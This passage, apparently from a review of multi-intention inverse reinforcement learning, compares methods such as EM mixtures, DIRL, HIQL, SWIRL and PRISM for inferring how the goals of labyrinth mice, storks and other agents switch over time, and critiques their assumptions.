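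The inferred K depends on α as well as on the data. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the Chinese restaurant process with EM and used neural networks for the reward functions. They varied α on a simulated task with three true intentions. The method found more intentions as α increased, and it performed best with α between about 0.5 and 1. Fixing K at the wrong value can do more harm than a poor choice of α. When they fixed K at 2 or 5 and varied the true number of intentions from one to six, the learned policies got worse whenever K was too low or too high. The versions that adapted K to the data were less sensitive to the true number.

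Two common objections to non-parametric models are that they take too long to compute and produce too many intentions. Zhu and colleagues raise both, and set K by hand for the labyrinth mice. The evidence on computing time is mixed. Choi and Kim's sampler converged much faster than EM on a grid of 64 squares, because EM solves a complete inverse reinforcement learning problem for each intention in every round and the sampler does not. Michini and How's method needed 15 seconds of preparation, compared with about half a second for the three single-reward methods, but each round was then at least five times as fast. But both studies used small worlds and simple rewards. Bighashdel and colleagues judged full Bayesian sampling too slow for neural networks. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that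 few researchers have attempted it where states and actions are continuous, as they are for most robots.

The objection about extra intentions is more serious for mice. According to Zhu and colleagues, these models often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them, which makes the results hard to interpret. This happens because the Chinese restaurant process bases the probability of a label on how many actions already have it, not on the previous action's label. A model can therefore give a mouse one goal at one junction, another at the next and the first again after that, with no penalty for switching. Later versions favour staying with the same intention, but they still need heavy computation. Zhu and colleagues also see an advantage in setting K by hand, since it lets researchers decide how finely to divide the behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful description,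 but it makes the number of intentions in their results partly the researchers' decision.

### Starting points, labels and names

Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. In an extreme case at the junction, both intentions start with a probability of 0.5 for water. Each then has a responsibility of one half for every trajectory, so refitting changes nothing and the score stays at −0.693. Random starting values avoid this problem, but EM can still reach other poor solutions. In the *Mario Bros* test, Choi and Kim restarted EM 100 times and still did not get a sensible grouping.

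The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues used ten starting points for the mice and kept the run with the highest score on the held-out trajectories. This biases that score slightly upward, because the held-out data helped to choose the model. Zhu, Fang and Zheng avoid this by choosing the run that best fits the training data. A better starting point can also help. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, first group the trajectories by their features and start EM from those groups.

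Mone and colleagues separate the two steps completely. A neural network groups trajectories that look alike, then an ordinary single-goal method fits a reward function to each group. If the result is poor, a researcher can see whether the grouping or the reward learning went wrong, and K need not be known. But similar behaviour isn't the same as a shared goal. Two mice that run to the port from opposite ends of the labyrinth make different turns for the same reason, and a method that groups by movement may separate them.

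EM with a fixed level of randomness can make a related mistake. Suppose that some mice choose water at the junction 90 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent. The fitted mixture will contain two intentions with different reward functions, although both groups may want the same thing and differ only in how carefully they choose. Zhu, Fang and Zheng therefore give each trajectory two hidden labels, one for its reward function and one for its *temperature*, the degree of randomness in its actions. In their simulations, where both rewards and temperature varied, this model predicted new trajectories better than a mixture with the same number of components that varied only the rewards.

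The numbering of the intentions is arbitrary. Swapping intentions 1 and 2 throughout a fitted model does not change its predictions, so no amount of data can determine how they should be numbered. This causes problems when researchers fit a separate model to each animal, because intention 1 in one mouse may correspond to intention 2 in another. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by fitting one model to all the animals together, then using it as the starting point for fitting each animal's own model.

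Researchers name the goals after the algorithm has found them. Choi and Kim knew who had played each game, so they could check that the coin collector's cluster had a positive reward for coins and a negative one for killing enemies. Zhu and colleagues had no such labels for their mice. When they fitted two intentions to the mice that were not thirsty, one of the policies kept the animals wandering inside the labyrinth, and the researchers named it "exploring".

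The researchers used a similar word in a second task, where thirsty mice chose between two spouts and the spout that gave water changed from time to time. Two and three intentions both fitted well, and the researchers chose three because they found them biologically interpretable. Under "exploration", a mouse switched spouts whether or not it had just received water. Under "exploitation", it stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not. Under "disengaged", it mostly stayed after receiving water and chose at random after receiving none. The name "exploration" has some support, since this behaviour appeared mainly just after the rewarded spout had changed, when trying the other one makes sense. But switching between two spouts has little in common with wandering through a maze, and "disengaged" describes a state of mind that the researchers inferred only from the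 mice's choices.

Naming a reward class after a movement involves fewer assumptions than naming it after a motive. Zhu, Fang and Zheng applied their model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and named two of its four reward classes this way, one for migrating south-west and one for staying in the north. They then compared the classes with the birds' ages and found that younger storks were more likely to belong to the south-western class and older ones to the northern class. This is some evidence that the classes reflect a real difference between the birds, but it does not reveal the motive. Older storks may stay because they can drive younger ones away from local food, or because conditions early in life shaped their habits, and the trajectories are consistent with both.

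## How do the models detect that an animal has changed its goal?

A mixture model assigns one intention to each whole trajectory, so it cannot describe a mouse that runs to the water port and then runs home. To describe that mouse, a model must allow the reward function to change during the run and infer when it changed from the mouse's movements alone. The studies of the labyrinth mice do this in two ways. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), introduced by Ashwood and colleagues, represents the reward as a weighted sum of several reward maps, with weights that drift over time. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), from Zhu and colleagues, the animal switches between separate reward functions.

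### Weights that drift

In DIRL, the reward for being at node s at time t is

rₜ(s) = the sum over k of wₖ(t) × uₖ(s)

Each map uₖ gives every node a fixed reward, and its weight wₖ(t) changes with time. Suppose one map has a reward of 1 at the water port, another has 1 at the entrance, and both are 0 elsewhere. Weights of 8 and 2 make the port worth 8 and the entrance 2. A few seconds later the weights might be 5 and 5, and then 2 and 8.

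The maps keep the number of unknowns manageable. Two maps and their weights require estimating 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 for a model with a separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 20 time steps.

Ashwood and colleagues also assume that the weights follow a random walk:

wₖ(t) = wₖ(t − 1) + a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The models assume that goals change gradually, because thirst, hunger and fatigue vary slowly compared with individual decisions. During fitting, this assumption penalises sudden changes. A change of size d in one step lowers the score by d² ÷ 2σ². If σ is 0.25, a jump of 1 lowers the score by 8 units of log-likelihood, while the same change in ten equal steps lowers it by only 0.8 in total.

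The algorithm starts with random maps and weights, then alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded actions more probable, with a penalty on large values.
2. Hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, with the penalty on sudden change.

Between updates, the method recalculates the rewards and uses soft value iteration to find the policies. Each time step has its own reward function, so it needs its own policy, calculated as if the current rewards would last. Sheng and colleagues list the amount of computation this takes as one of the method's drawbacks.

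The weights are the same for all runs and depend only on the time since the run began, so the model gives every mouse the same blend of goals six seconds after it enters the maze, whatever it has done so far. DIRL therefore estimates how goals change over a typical run and cannot detect that a particular mouse turned for home early. This is one reason Ashwood and colleagues selected runs that followed a similar course.

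### A chain of hidden goals

In HIQL, exactly one intention is active at each step, and it is chosen by a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The model has three sets of unknowns: the probability that a run starts with each intention, the probability of switching from each intention to each other one, and a reward function for each intention. If the mouse keeps the intention "water" with probability 0.95 at every step, that intention lasts 20 steps on average.

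The observer sees the actions but not the intentions, so the model is a *hidden Markov model*. Fitting it requires the responsibility of each intention for each step, which is the probability that the intention was active then, given the observed actions. Adding up every possible history of intentions would be slow, since two intentions over 20 steps allow more than a million histories. The *forward-backward algorithm* computes the same probabilities by going through the run once in each direction.

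The forward pass calculates fₜ(i), the probability of the actions so far together with intention i being active now. At the first step, this is the starting probability of i multiplied by πᵢ(a₁ | s₁). After that,

fₜ(i) = πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) × the sum over j of fₜ₋₁(j) × P(j → i)

where P(j → i) is the probability of moving from intention j to intention i. The backward pass calculates bₜ(i), the probability of all the later actions if intention i is active now. It starts with a value of 1 at the last step and works back:

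bₜ(i) = the sum over j of P(i → j) × πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) × bₜ₊₁(j)

The responsibility of intention i for step t is fₜ(i) × bₜ(i), divided by the sum of the same product over all intentions.

Neighbouring actions help to interpret an ambiguous one. For example, a mouse in a maze might want either water or to go home. The two intentions are equally probable at the start, and the mouse keeps its current intention with probability 0.9 at each step. At a junction, it moves deeper into the maze with probability 0.9 if it wants water and 0.1 if it wants to go home. Otherwise it turns back. The mouse moves deeper and then pauses, and a pause is equally probable under both intentions.

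After the first move, the responsibility of water is 0.9. By the next step the mouse may have switched, so the probability that it still wants water is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The pause leaves this figure unchanged. If the mouse then moves deeper again, the backward pass gives 0.82 for water and 0.18 for home, and the responsibility of water for the pause rises to

0.82 × 0.82 ÷ (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18) = 0.95

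If the mouse turns back after the pause, the two backward values swap and the responsibility is exactly 0.5. The evidence from before and after the pause cancels out, so under the model it is equally likely that the mouse had already changed its goal or had not.

The same calculation separates mistakes from changes of goal. Suppose the mouse moves deeper, turns back once and moves deeper again. The turn back alone would give water a responsibility of only 0.1, but the moves before and after it raise this to 0.70, so the model treats the turn as a probable mistake. If the chance of keeping an intention were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the responsibility would be 0.88, because a model with more persistent intentions requires more evidence to infer a switch.

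### Three separate updates

Once the algorithm has the responsibilities, it re-estimates the three sets of unknowns. Zhu and colleagues prove that it can re-estimate each set separately. The probability of a run together with its intentions is a product of starting, switching and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which each set of unknowns appears in a separate part.

- The new starting probability of an intention is its average responsibility for the first step of a run.
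- The new probability of switching from one intention to another is the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of steps from which the mouse could have made one. With 10 expected switches from water to home in 200 expected steps of water, it is 0.05.
- The new reward function for each intention comes from single-goal inverse reinforcement learning on the steps that probably belong to it.

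For the last update, HIQL randomly includes each step in an intention's data, with a probability equal to that intention's responsibility for the step. Zhu and colleagues then apply inverse action-value iteration or inverse Q-learning. They repeat the whole procedure until the estimates settle.

Each fit starts with the probability of keeping an intention set to about 0.95. The updates can change it to any value, but expectation-maximisation can stop at a solution near its starting point, so some of the persistence in the results may come from this starting value.

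### The goals of the labyrinth mice

For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues recovered one map with a large reward at the water port and another with a large reward at the entrance. The port was worth more than the entrance when the mouse entered the maze, but less after about six seconds. Adding a third map only produced a second version of the water map.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue. Fatigue seems unlikely after six seconds, because each animal made over a hundred trips in a night. In 199 of the 200 selected runs, the mouse reached the port within eight seconds, so the change comes at about the time the mice arrived and drank. The researchers also filled out shorter runs with extra time steps at the entrance, which favours the entrance late in the run.

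The mice that were not thirsty also had a home map, with a weight that rose during the run. Their other map had rewards at many nodes, with a very low value at the entrance and a very high one at a nearby node. Ashwood and colleagues call it the "explore" map and consider it one of their most exciting findings. But this map would also fit a mouse that only wanted to get away from the entrance. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest form of this ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

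Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to the same runs. The intentions they inferred were "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice and "exploring" and "tired" for the others, similar to these pairs of maps. "Thirsty" was most probable at the start of a run and "tired" later. A thirsty mouse was more likely to switch from water to home than from home to water.

In the fitted Markov chain, an exploring mouse was more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to keep exploring. Each step is one second, so exploring would last less than two seconds on average. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues found that these mice spent nearly all their time in the maze exploring. The selected runs are short and similar, and probably contain little of the long wandering that fills the rest of the night.

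The two methods agree on the main destinations, but they used the same trajectories, so this is weaker support than two independent studies would provide.

### A separate model for each mouse

*Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) replaces DIRL's drifting weights with a Markov chain, and calls the new method discrete DIRL. Like HIQL, it uses the forward-backward algorithm to find which reward map is active. But it estimates the maps by a maximum entropy method, and it also assumes that neighbouring places tend to have similar rewards and that the animal tends to stay in its current internal state. The second assumption works roughly like adding imaginary steps in which the animal didn't switch states. The researchers chose the number of these steps, between 1 and 1,000, by testing predictions on held-out data.

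DIRL had to pool runs from many mice. The discrete version has fewer unknowns, so Jha and colleagues could fit it to each of the ten thirsty mice separately. They used the whole night instead of selected runs, leaving out only the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze. This gave an average of 15,000 steps per mouse, at one per second.

Three internal states were typically enough, and adding a fourth helped little. Every mouse had a water-seeking state, which it was in about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. In the other two states, mice explored different parts of the maze. Five mice used all three states about equally. The other five mostly used two and only occasionally entered the third. For some of those five, the highest rewards in the third state were at junctions. Jha and colleagues suggest that these mice were deciding where to go next, but a high reward at junctions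 is weak evidence for that.

In one example mouse, the probability of staying in each state from one second to the next was between 0.93 and 0.95, so a state lasted about 14 to 20 seconds on average. These durations are much more plausible for a goal than the two seconds HIQL gave to exploring, although the assumption that states persist helped to produce them.

The water-seeking state covers more than direct runs to the port, which took up a much smaller share of the mice's time when Rosenberg and colleagues measured them. In one recording that Jha and colleagues show, a mouse in this state lingers at the port. In the main results, a second kind of exploration also replaces the home map, which was prominent in the short runs. The goals that a model recovers thus depend heavily on which parts of the night the researchers include.

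### Three strategies at two spouts

Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to 64 sessions of the two-spout task from nine mice. Once a mouse had made at least 20 choices and had got 75 per cent of the last 15 right, the water moved to the other spout.

Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, because its position is of little use in this task. This gives 64 possible states. Longer histories made predictions worse, because each extra choice quadruples the number of states and leaves too little data for each one.

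The mice chose correctly 74 per cent of the time overall. They were right 86 per cent of the time under the intention "exploitation", 64 per cent under "disengaged" and 56 per cent under "exploration". Some difference was inevitable, because exploitation is the best policy in this task and steps that fit it will usually be correct.

Exploitation became less probable just after the water moved, then recovered as the mouse's performance improved. Mice that had been exploiting consistently before the move were also more likely to explore in the first few choices afterwards. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration is a deliberate response by an engaged animal, distinct from disengagement. The pattern supports treating exploration and exploitation as separate intentions, but it doesn't show that they have different goals, since a mouse that wants water throughout could use both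 strategies to find it.

### Smooth or abrupt change?

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. They base this partly on simpler experiments, in which animals make a series of decisions about what they see or hear. Earlier models of such experiments assumed that an animal uses one strategy throughout or changes it slowly. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) challenged both assumptions with data from mice and people.

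Ashwood, Roy and colleagues used a hidden Markov model and found that mice used several strategies, each lasting for tens to hundreds of decisions. The mice often switched more than once in a session. In an "engaged" state they relied heavily on the stimulus, and in several other states they were biased and made frequent errors. Many lapses, the errors that well-trained animals make even on easy decisions, may therefore happen in periods when the animal is using another strategy, rather than at random.

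Other researchers have found similar states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice licking left or right to classify sounds or images switched between several levels of performance. The model in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* has two engaged and two disengaged states, and switches between them depend partly on what the animal has experienced. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies discrete intentions to people playing public good games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Models based on learning from reward explained behaviour better when the intentions were added.

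These findings make abrupt changes of goal in a maze plausible, but they don't establish them. A strategy for judging a stimulus isn't a reward function, and a mouse may switch from an engaged strategy to a biased one while still wanting the same water. Perceptual strategies also last for tens or hundreds of decisions, while a mouse in the labyrinth can run to the port and start for home within ten decisions.

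The more direct evidence is a simulation in which Zhu and colleagues knew the true goals. An agent on a five-by-five grid set out for the far corner. Whenever it hit a barrier, it had a 30 per cent chance of switching between going on and returning to the start, and at the eighth step it had a 50 per cent chance of giving up. HIQL recovered the average timing of these changes almost exactly. DIRL overestimated the probability of giving up at first and underestimated it after the eighth step. At its best setting, DIRL recovered the values for the first goal more accurately than HIQL did, but it recovered those for the second poorly.

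Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve DIRL by raising σ, the typical size of a change in the weights, from 0.01 to 10. With enough data, this made little difference, and they concluded that DIRL would have trouble representing abrupt changes.

HIQL may also have done better because the simulated agent switched at different times in different runs, while DIRL has one set of weights for all of them. However large σ is, those weights can jump only at the same step in every run. Suppose half the mice in a group switch from water to home at second 4 and the other half at second 8. Between those times, DIRL has to find one compromise policy for the whole group, while HIQL can use each mouse's recent turns to infer its goal. HIQL would have much the same advantage if each mouse changed gradually but on its own schedule. So the test shows that tracking each run separately helps, but not whether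 the changes are abrupt. The same problem affects the comparison on real mice, where HIQL also predicted held-out runs better. A fairer test would compare HIQL with a smooth model that has separate weights for each run.

A smooth average is not evidence against abrupt change. When Zhu and colleagues averaged HIQL's estimates over 200 runs, the probability of "thirsty" fell gradually, even though each mouse in the model can only switch goals suddenly.

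More tellingly, Jha and colleagues report that the weights in the original DIRL study showed discrete switches even though the model favours gradual change. (The original paper describes the weight on water as tailing off.) DIRL can produce such switches when the data support them, because its penalty on sudden change applies once, to the common weights, whereas the log-likelihood adds up over all 160 runs used for fitting. A small improvement in each run is therefore enough to outweigh the penalty. A sudden switch in the common weights would mean that most of the mice changed direction at about the same moment, as one would expect if they turned for home after drinking.

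Part of the dispute cannot be settled by behaviour at all. Shehab and colleagues consider an agent whose rewards change over time and who takes the coming changes into account. They use an earlier result that, for any policy with no zero probabilities, every reward function of the form

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ × (the average of vₜ₊₁(s′) over the possible next states s′)

produces exactly that policy. The function v, the value of each state at each time, can be anything as long as it is zero at the end. By choosing a v that fluctuates, a researcher could explain perfectly constant behaviour with rewards that change at every step.

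To choose among the possible explanations, a researcher has to add a preference. Shehab and colleagues study two. The first is for rewards that switch as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the run, finds the longest stretch that a single reward function can explain, and then does the same for what remains. They prove that no other solution has fewer switches. The second preference is for rewards made from as few maps as possible, with weights that are free to change, as in DIRL. The two preferences can give different reward histories for the same behaviour, so a researcher who looks for the fewest switches has partly assumed that goals change abruptly.

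The strongest recent case for continuous change is a model with no separate goals to switch between. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour as a changing blend of *motifs*, which are patterns of state and action that recur in different contexts. For example, a mouse that grooms its side may combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. The value of an action is a weighted sum of the motifs, and in freely moving mice the weights follow a random walk, as they do in DIRL.

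Wang and colleagues checked whether the mixing of motifs was just a blurred version of discrete switching. If it were, the motifs should mix mainly when the mouse changes from one behaviour to another. They compared the motif weights with human labels for six behaviours in 200 video clips of freely moving mice. The largest motif made up only about 11 per cent of the total weight, both near changes of behaviour and in the middle of a steady one, whereas in a smoothed version of the human labels, a single label made up almost all the weight during steady behaviour. A neural network could also identify the labelled behaviour from the motif weights 96 per cent of the time. When they replaced the weights with 64 discrete clusters and smoothed the changes between them, accuracy fell to 62 per cent, not far above the 56 per cent expected from always guessing the most common behaviour.

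Both results have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data determine the motifs only up to a linear transformation, so another equally good set of motifs might concentrate the weight in fewer of them. They also split the neural network's data at random by frame, at 30 frames a second, so most test frames had almost identical neighbours in the training data. This makes it easier to identify behaviour from weights that change smoothly.

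They also applied the model to the labyrinth, but first used Ke and colleagues' method to divide the trajectories into seeking water, going home and exploring. The goals were therefore discrete before the analysis began, and most of the motifs served mainly one of the three. The evidence for continuous mixing comes from postures and movements that last fractions of a second. A mouse could blend running, turning and sniffing while wanting water the whole time.

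## How does the animal's past influence which goal it pursues?

A mouse that has just drunk has less reason to seek water than one that hasn't drunk for an hour, but neither DIRL nor HIQL can represent this directly. In DIRL, the weights on the goals depend only on the time since the run began, and in HIQL, the probability of a switch depends only on the current intention. Two later models use more of the past. In SWIRL, by Ke and colleagues, the mouse's location affects which intention comes next, and its last few locations affect the rewards. PRISM, by Sheng and colleagues, uses a small neural network that can draw on the whole trajectory up to the current step.

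### What a memoryless chain leaves out

Suppose an exploring mouse switches to seeking water with a probability of 0.02 each second. The chance of switching within ten seconds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Under a Markov chain, this chance is the same for a mouse that drank a moment ago and for one that has been exploring for ten minutes. But thirst and fatigue build up over time. A mouse that has just drunk also gains nothing by staying at the port, because of the port's 90-second pause.

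A memoryless chain also makes a change of goal equally likely at every step of a route. Suppose a mouse wants water for exactly the six moves that take it to the port, and then always wants to go home. It switches once in every six steps, so the fitted probability of switching is one in six. Under the chain, the mouse has only a 40 per cent chance, (5/6)⁵, of wanting water for all six moves, although it always does.

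This matters less for inferring past goals than for predicting future ones. Once the mouse has made six turns towards the port, the forward-backward algorithm can infer that it wanted water throughout, even with a poor estimate of the switching probability. The chain causes more errors where the turns are ambiguous, because the inferred goal then depends mostly on the assumed switching probability.

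Researchers can fit a Markov chain to an animal's behaviour without believing that the animal has no memory. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* uses one to model roundworms following an odour, with switching probabilities that depend on what the worm smells. The paper explicitly does not claim that the worms' behaviour is Markovian. The time the worms spent in each state drifted over many minutes, which a chain with fixed probabilities would not produce.

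### Adding location and recent steps

Like HIQL, SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning) has a short list of intentions with one active at a time, but the probability of each next intention depends on the mouse's location as well as its current intention. With three intentions and 127 nodes, the model has 1,143 switching probabilities instead of nine. In the six-move example, it can place the change of goal at the end of the route instead of spreading it over every step.

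Ke and colleagues justify this by arguing that a mouse still near the port has probably just drunk and is likely to want something else, while a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. Location therefore serves as a rough substitute for the time since the last drink. It can mislead, because a mouse can run straight from the port to the far side of the maze within seconds.

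SWIRL also allows the reward to depend on the last L locations, including the current one. If the reward depended only on the current location, a reward for being at the port would lead the model to predict that the mouse will stay there. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, the value Ke and colleagues use, staying for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. With L = 2, the reward can be high for arriving at the port and low for remaining there.

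To calculate long-run values with such rewards, SWIRL treats each sequence of L locations as a single state. It can then use soft value iteration as before, but the number of states grows exponentially with L. The labyrinth has 127 nodes, which give 127² = 16,129 pairs, about 2 million triples and about 260 million sequences of four. Most of these sequences are impossible because consecutive nodes must be neighbours. Only 379 pairs can occur, even counting those in which the mouse stays where it is. A program that stored only the possible sequences would need much less memory, but its table would still roughly triple with each extra location. Fitting SWIRL took 15 to 30 minutes with L = 2 and two to three hours with L = 4, though the two were run on different graphics processors.

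The fitting procedure is otherwise close to that of HIQL. The forward pass becomes

fₜ(i) = πᵢ(aₜ | the last L locations) × the sum over j of fₜ₋₁(j) × P(j → i | sₜ₋₁)

The only changes are that the policy depends on a longer history and the switching probability depends on location. A maximum entropy method then estimates the rewards.

Ke and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid. The agent alternated between going home and going for water, and it was more likely to switch to home after visiting the water and to water after returning home. Under the water intention, it received a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying. The researchers generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps, fitted the models to 80 per cent of them and repeated the fit ten times. To separate the effects of the two additions, they compared four versions:

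| Version | Switching depends on location | Reward depends on previous location | Recovered the rewards accurately | Identified the active goal reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 | No | No | No | No |
| I-2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| S-1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| S-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ke and colleagues attribute the unreliable goal labels of I-1 and I-2 to the rule that the agent gets water only once per visit. But S-1, whose rewards also have no memory, still labelled the goals well. Location-dependent switching therefore seems to be what matters for finding when the goal changed, while finding the rewards required both additions. The full model remained accurate when the researchers scrambled less than 10 per cent of the states and actions in the training data, and gave reasonable results up to about 30 per cent. These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold,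 since the simulated agent had exactly the two kinds of dependence that the model can represent.

### Water, home and exploring

For the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice, and did not give the model the location of the water port or the entrance. They settled on three intentions. The first had a high reward at the water port, and the second had one at the central junction, which the mice pass when they enter and leave. The third, named "explore", had high rewards across the rest of the maze. Adding a fourth intention mainly split "explore" into two similar reward maps.

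Under the water intention, reaching the port had a high reward wherever the mouse had come from. Under the explore intention, the reward depended on the mouse's previous location. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there, and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere. The preference for leaving makes sense when the port has just shut. The reward of 0.7 fits the name "explore" less well, since it means that the port still attracts the mouse under this intention.

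Two locations are not enough to represent the 90-second rule. If a mouse leaves the port and returns ten seconds later with the same intention, the model assigns its arrival the same reward as after an hour's absence. The trajectories also record which nodes the mouse visits but not how long it stays, so a long rest and a brief pause can look alike.

A preference for leaving the port doesn't strictly require memory either. In a maze where every move has a definite outcome, "was at the port and is still there" just describes the action of staying. HIQL already assigns rewards to pairs of location and action, so it could represent the same preference. The habit of going forward instead of back, which Rosenberg and colleagues observed, does require memory, because which way is forward depends on where the mouse was before it reached the junction. A reward for this habit has to cover at least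 three locations in a row. That may be why SWIRL predicted the mice's moves even better with L = 3 and L = 4, although the maps and the timing of the goals barely changed. Ke and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on a longer record of where it has been.

The full model's main benefit was in how it divided the trajectories. With S-2, visits to the port usually came near the end of a period of seeking water, and visits to the central junction came at the end of a period of going home. The other three versions found many rapid switches between goals, and periods of "seeking water" in which the mouse never went to the port. Ke and colleagues infer from this that mice are unlikely to change their goals quickly. A more cautious reading is that rapid switching can be an artefact of a model that lacks memory. If a model can't represent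 the reason a mouse leaves a place, it has to explain the departure as a mistake or a change of goal. The number of goal changes it finds therefore depends partly on how much of the past each reward function can take into account.

The right amount of memory also differs between datasets. For mice wandering in an empty arena, making the rewards depend on the previous state worsened SWIRL's predictions.

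### A learned summary of the past

With SWIRL, the researcher has to choose L. PRISM (*probabilistic recurrent intention switching model*) avoids this by using a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. PRISM's hidden state has 128 numbers. At every step, the network takes in the mouse's location and action, updates these numbers and outputs a probability for each intention. After training, one of the numbers could track how many steps have passed since the mouse last visited the port. The network has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, and fitting the model to the labyrinth data took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

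If gₜ(k) is the network's probability for intention k at step t, the responsibility of that intention is

wₜ(k) = gₜ(k) × πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ (the sum over all intentions j of gₜ(j) × πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ))

Suppose the network gives water a probability of 0.7 and home 0.3. The mouse then moves deeper into the maze, which has a probability of 0.9 if its goal is water and 0.1 if its goal is home. The responsibility of water is 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95. If the mouse turns back instead, the responsibility of water is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.

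This formula does not include the intentions at other steps. In a hidden Markov model, the intention at one step affects the probability of the next, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other, and the algorithm has to pass information along the whole chain. In PRISM, the probabilities come from the recorded locations and actions. Given that record, knowing which intention was active at step 10 would not change the probabilities for step 11. The probability of a whole history of intentions is therefore the product of the probabilities for each step, and the model can calculate each step's probabilities separately. With K intentions, this takes K calculations per step instead of K².

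The drawback of this saving is that PRISM's recurrent network has access only to the record up to the current step, so it cannot use later moves to revise its estimate for a previous step. In the earlier example of a mouse that paused between two moves deeper into the maze, the forward-backward algorithm used the second move to raise the responsibility of water for the pause from 0.82 to 0.95.

Each round of fitting has three stages:

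1. Compute the responsibilities from the current network and reward functions.
2. Train the network to output probabilities closer to those responsibilities.
3. Refit each reward function by inverse action-value iteration, weighting every step by the intention's responsibility for it.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the network and the reward functions can be updated separately without approximation. The rewards depend only on the current location and action, so the past affects behaviour in this model only by changing the intention. SWIRL can instead explain some of the same behaviour with a reward function that depends on recent locations.

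The network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step, so the network does not predict the mouse's goal before the mouse moves. The responsibility formula then uses the same action again, which can make the inferred goal look more certain than the evidence warrants. Including the action in the input also affects what the model's prediction scores mean.

### The frustration counter and the labyrinth

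To check that PRISM can use a long history, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent with a hidden frustration counter. The agent set out for one corner of a five-by-five grid. The counter rose by one each time the agent ran into a barrier and returned to zero each time it switched between pursuing the goal and returning to the start. The probability of switching was 0.15 times the count, up to 0.9. The count cannot be worked out from the agent's location and current goal, so a memoryless chain cannot represent the rule.

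In the trajectory that Sheng and colleagues show, PRISM's probability for giving up followed the counter and rose sharply after repeated barriers. PRISM's advantage was less clear in recovering the goals themselves. The researchers measured the average error in value of each method's policies over 1,024 trajectories, testing on a fifth of them at a time. For the goal of returning to the start, the error was 5.60 with PRISM, 6.12 with HIQL and 6.74 with a single reward function fitted by inverse action-value iteration. For the original goal, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but the single reward function did better on the original one. PRISM's lead over HIQL was also at most about as large as the variation between test sets. A memoryless model can evidently recover much of what an agent wants even with the wrong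 rule for when the agent switches goals, because the agent's moves after a switch reveal the new goal.

For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues used the same trajectories as Ke and colleagues and again fitted three intentions. The "water" policy led from the entrance to the port, and the "home" policy pointed towards the entrance from all the main junctions. The "explore" policy had no dominant target and only slightly favoured some moves over others. SWIRL found the same three goals in these recordings, but Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions partly to allow this comparison.

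The changes between intentions also coincided with visits to the port and the entrance. For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for changing the network's probabilities from one step to the next, which they did not do in their other experiments. Some of the persistence of the goals in the labyrinth therefore comes from the fitting procedure.

PRISM's memory is also limited in practice. The network restarts with each 500-step trajectory, although each mouse's trajectories total about 11,900 steps on average. It can track what has happened since the trajectory began, but not how much the mouse drank in the previous hour, so it has only a partial record of the satiation and fatigue that motivated the model. The hidden state is also hard to interpret, because a good fit does not show whether its 128 numbers track something like thirst or just the mouse's last few turns.

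In a preliminary experiment, Sheng and colleagues tested a version that bases each intention's probability on the previous intention, as real-time use would require. It fitted the data about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. So models that fit about equally well can give different accounts of the animal's goals.

### Phases of a robot's task

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people moving objects with a remote-controlled robot arm. A camera image is too detailed to serve as a row in a table of states, so they passed each image through an existing vision network and grouped the results into 2,048 states. They also grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions.

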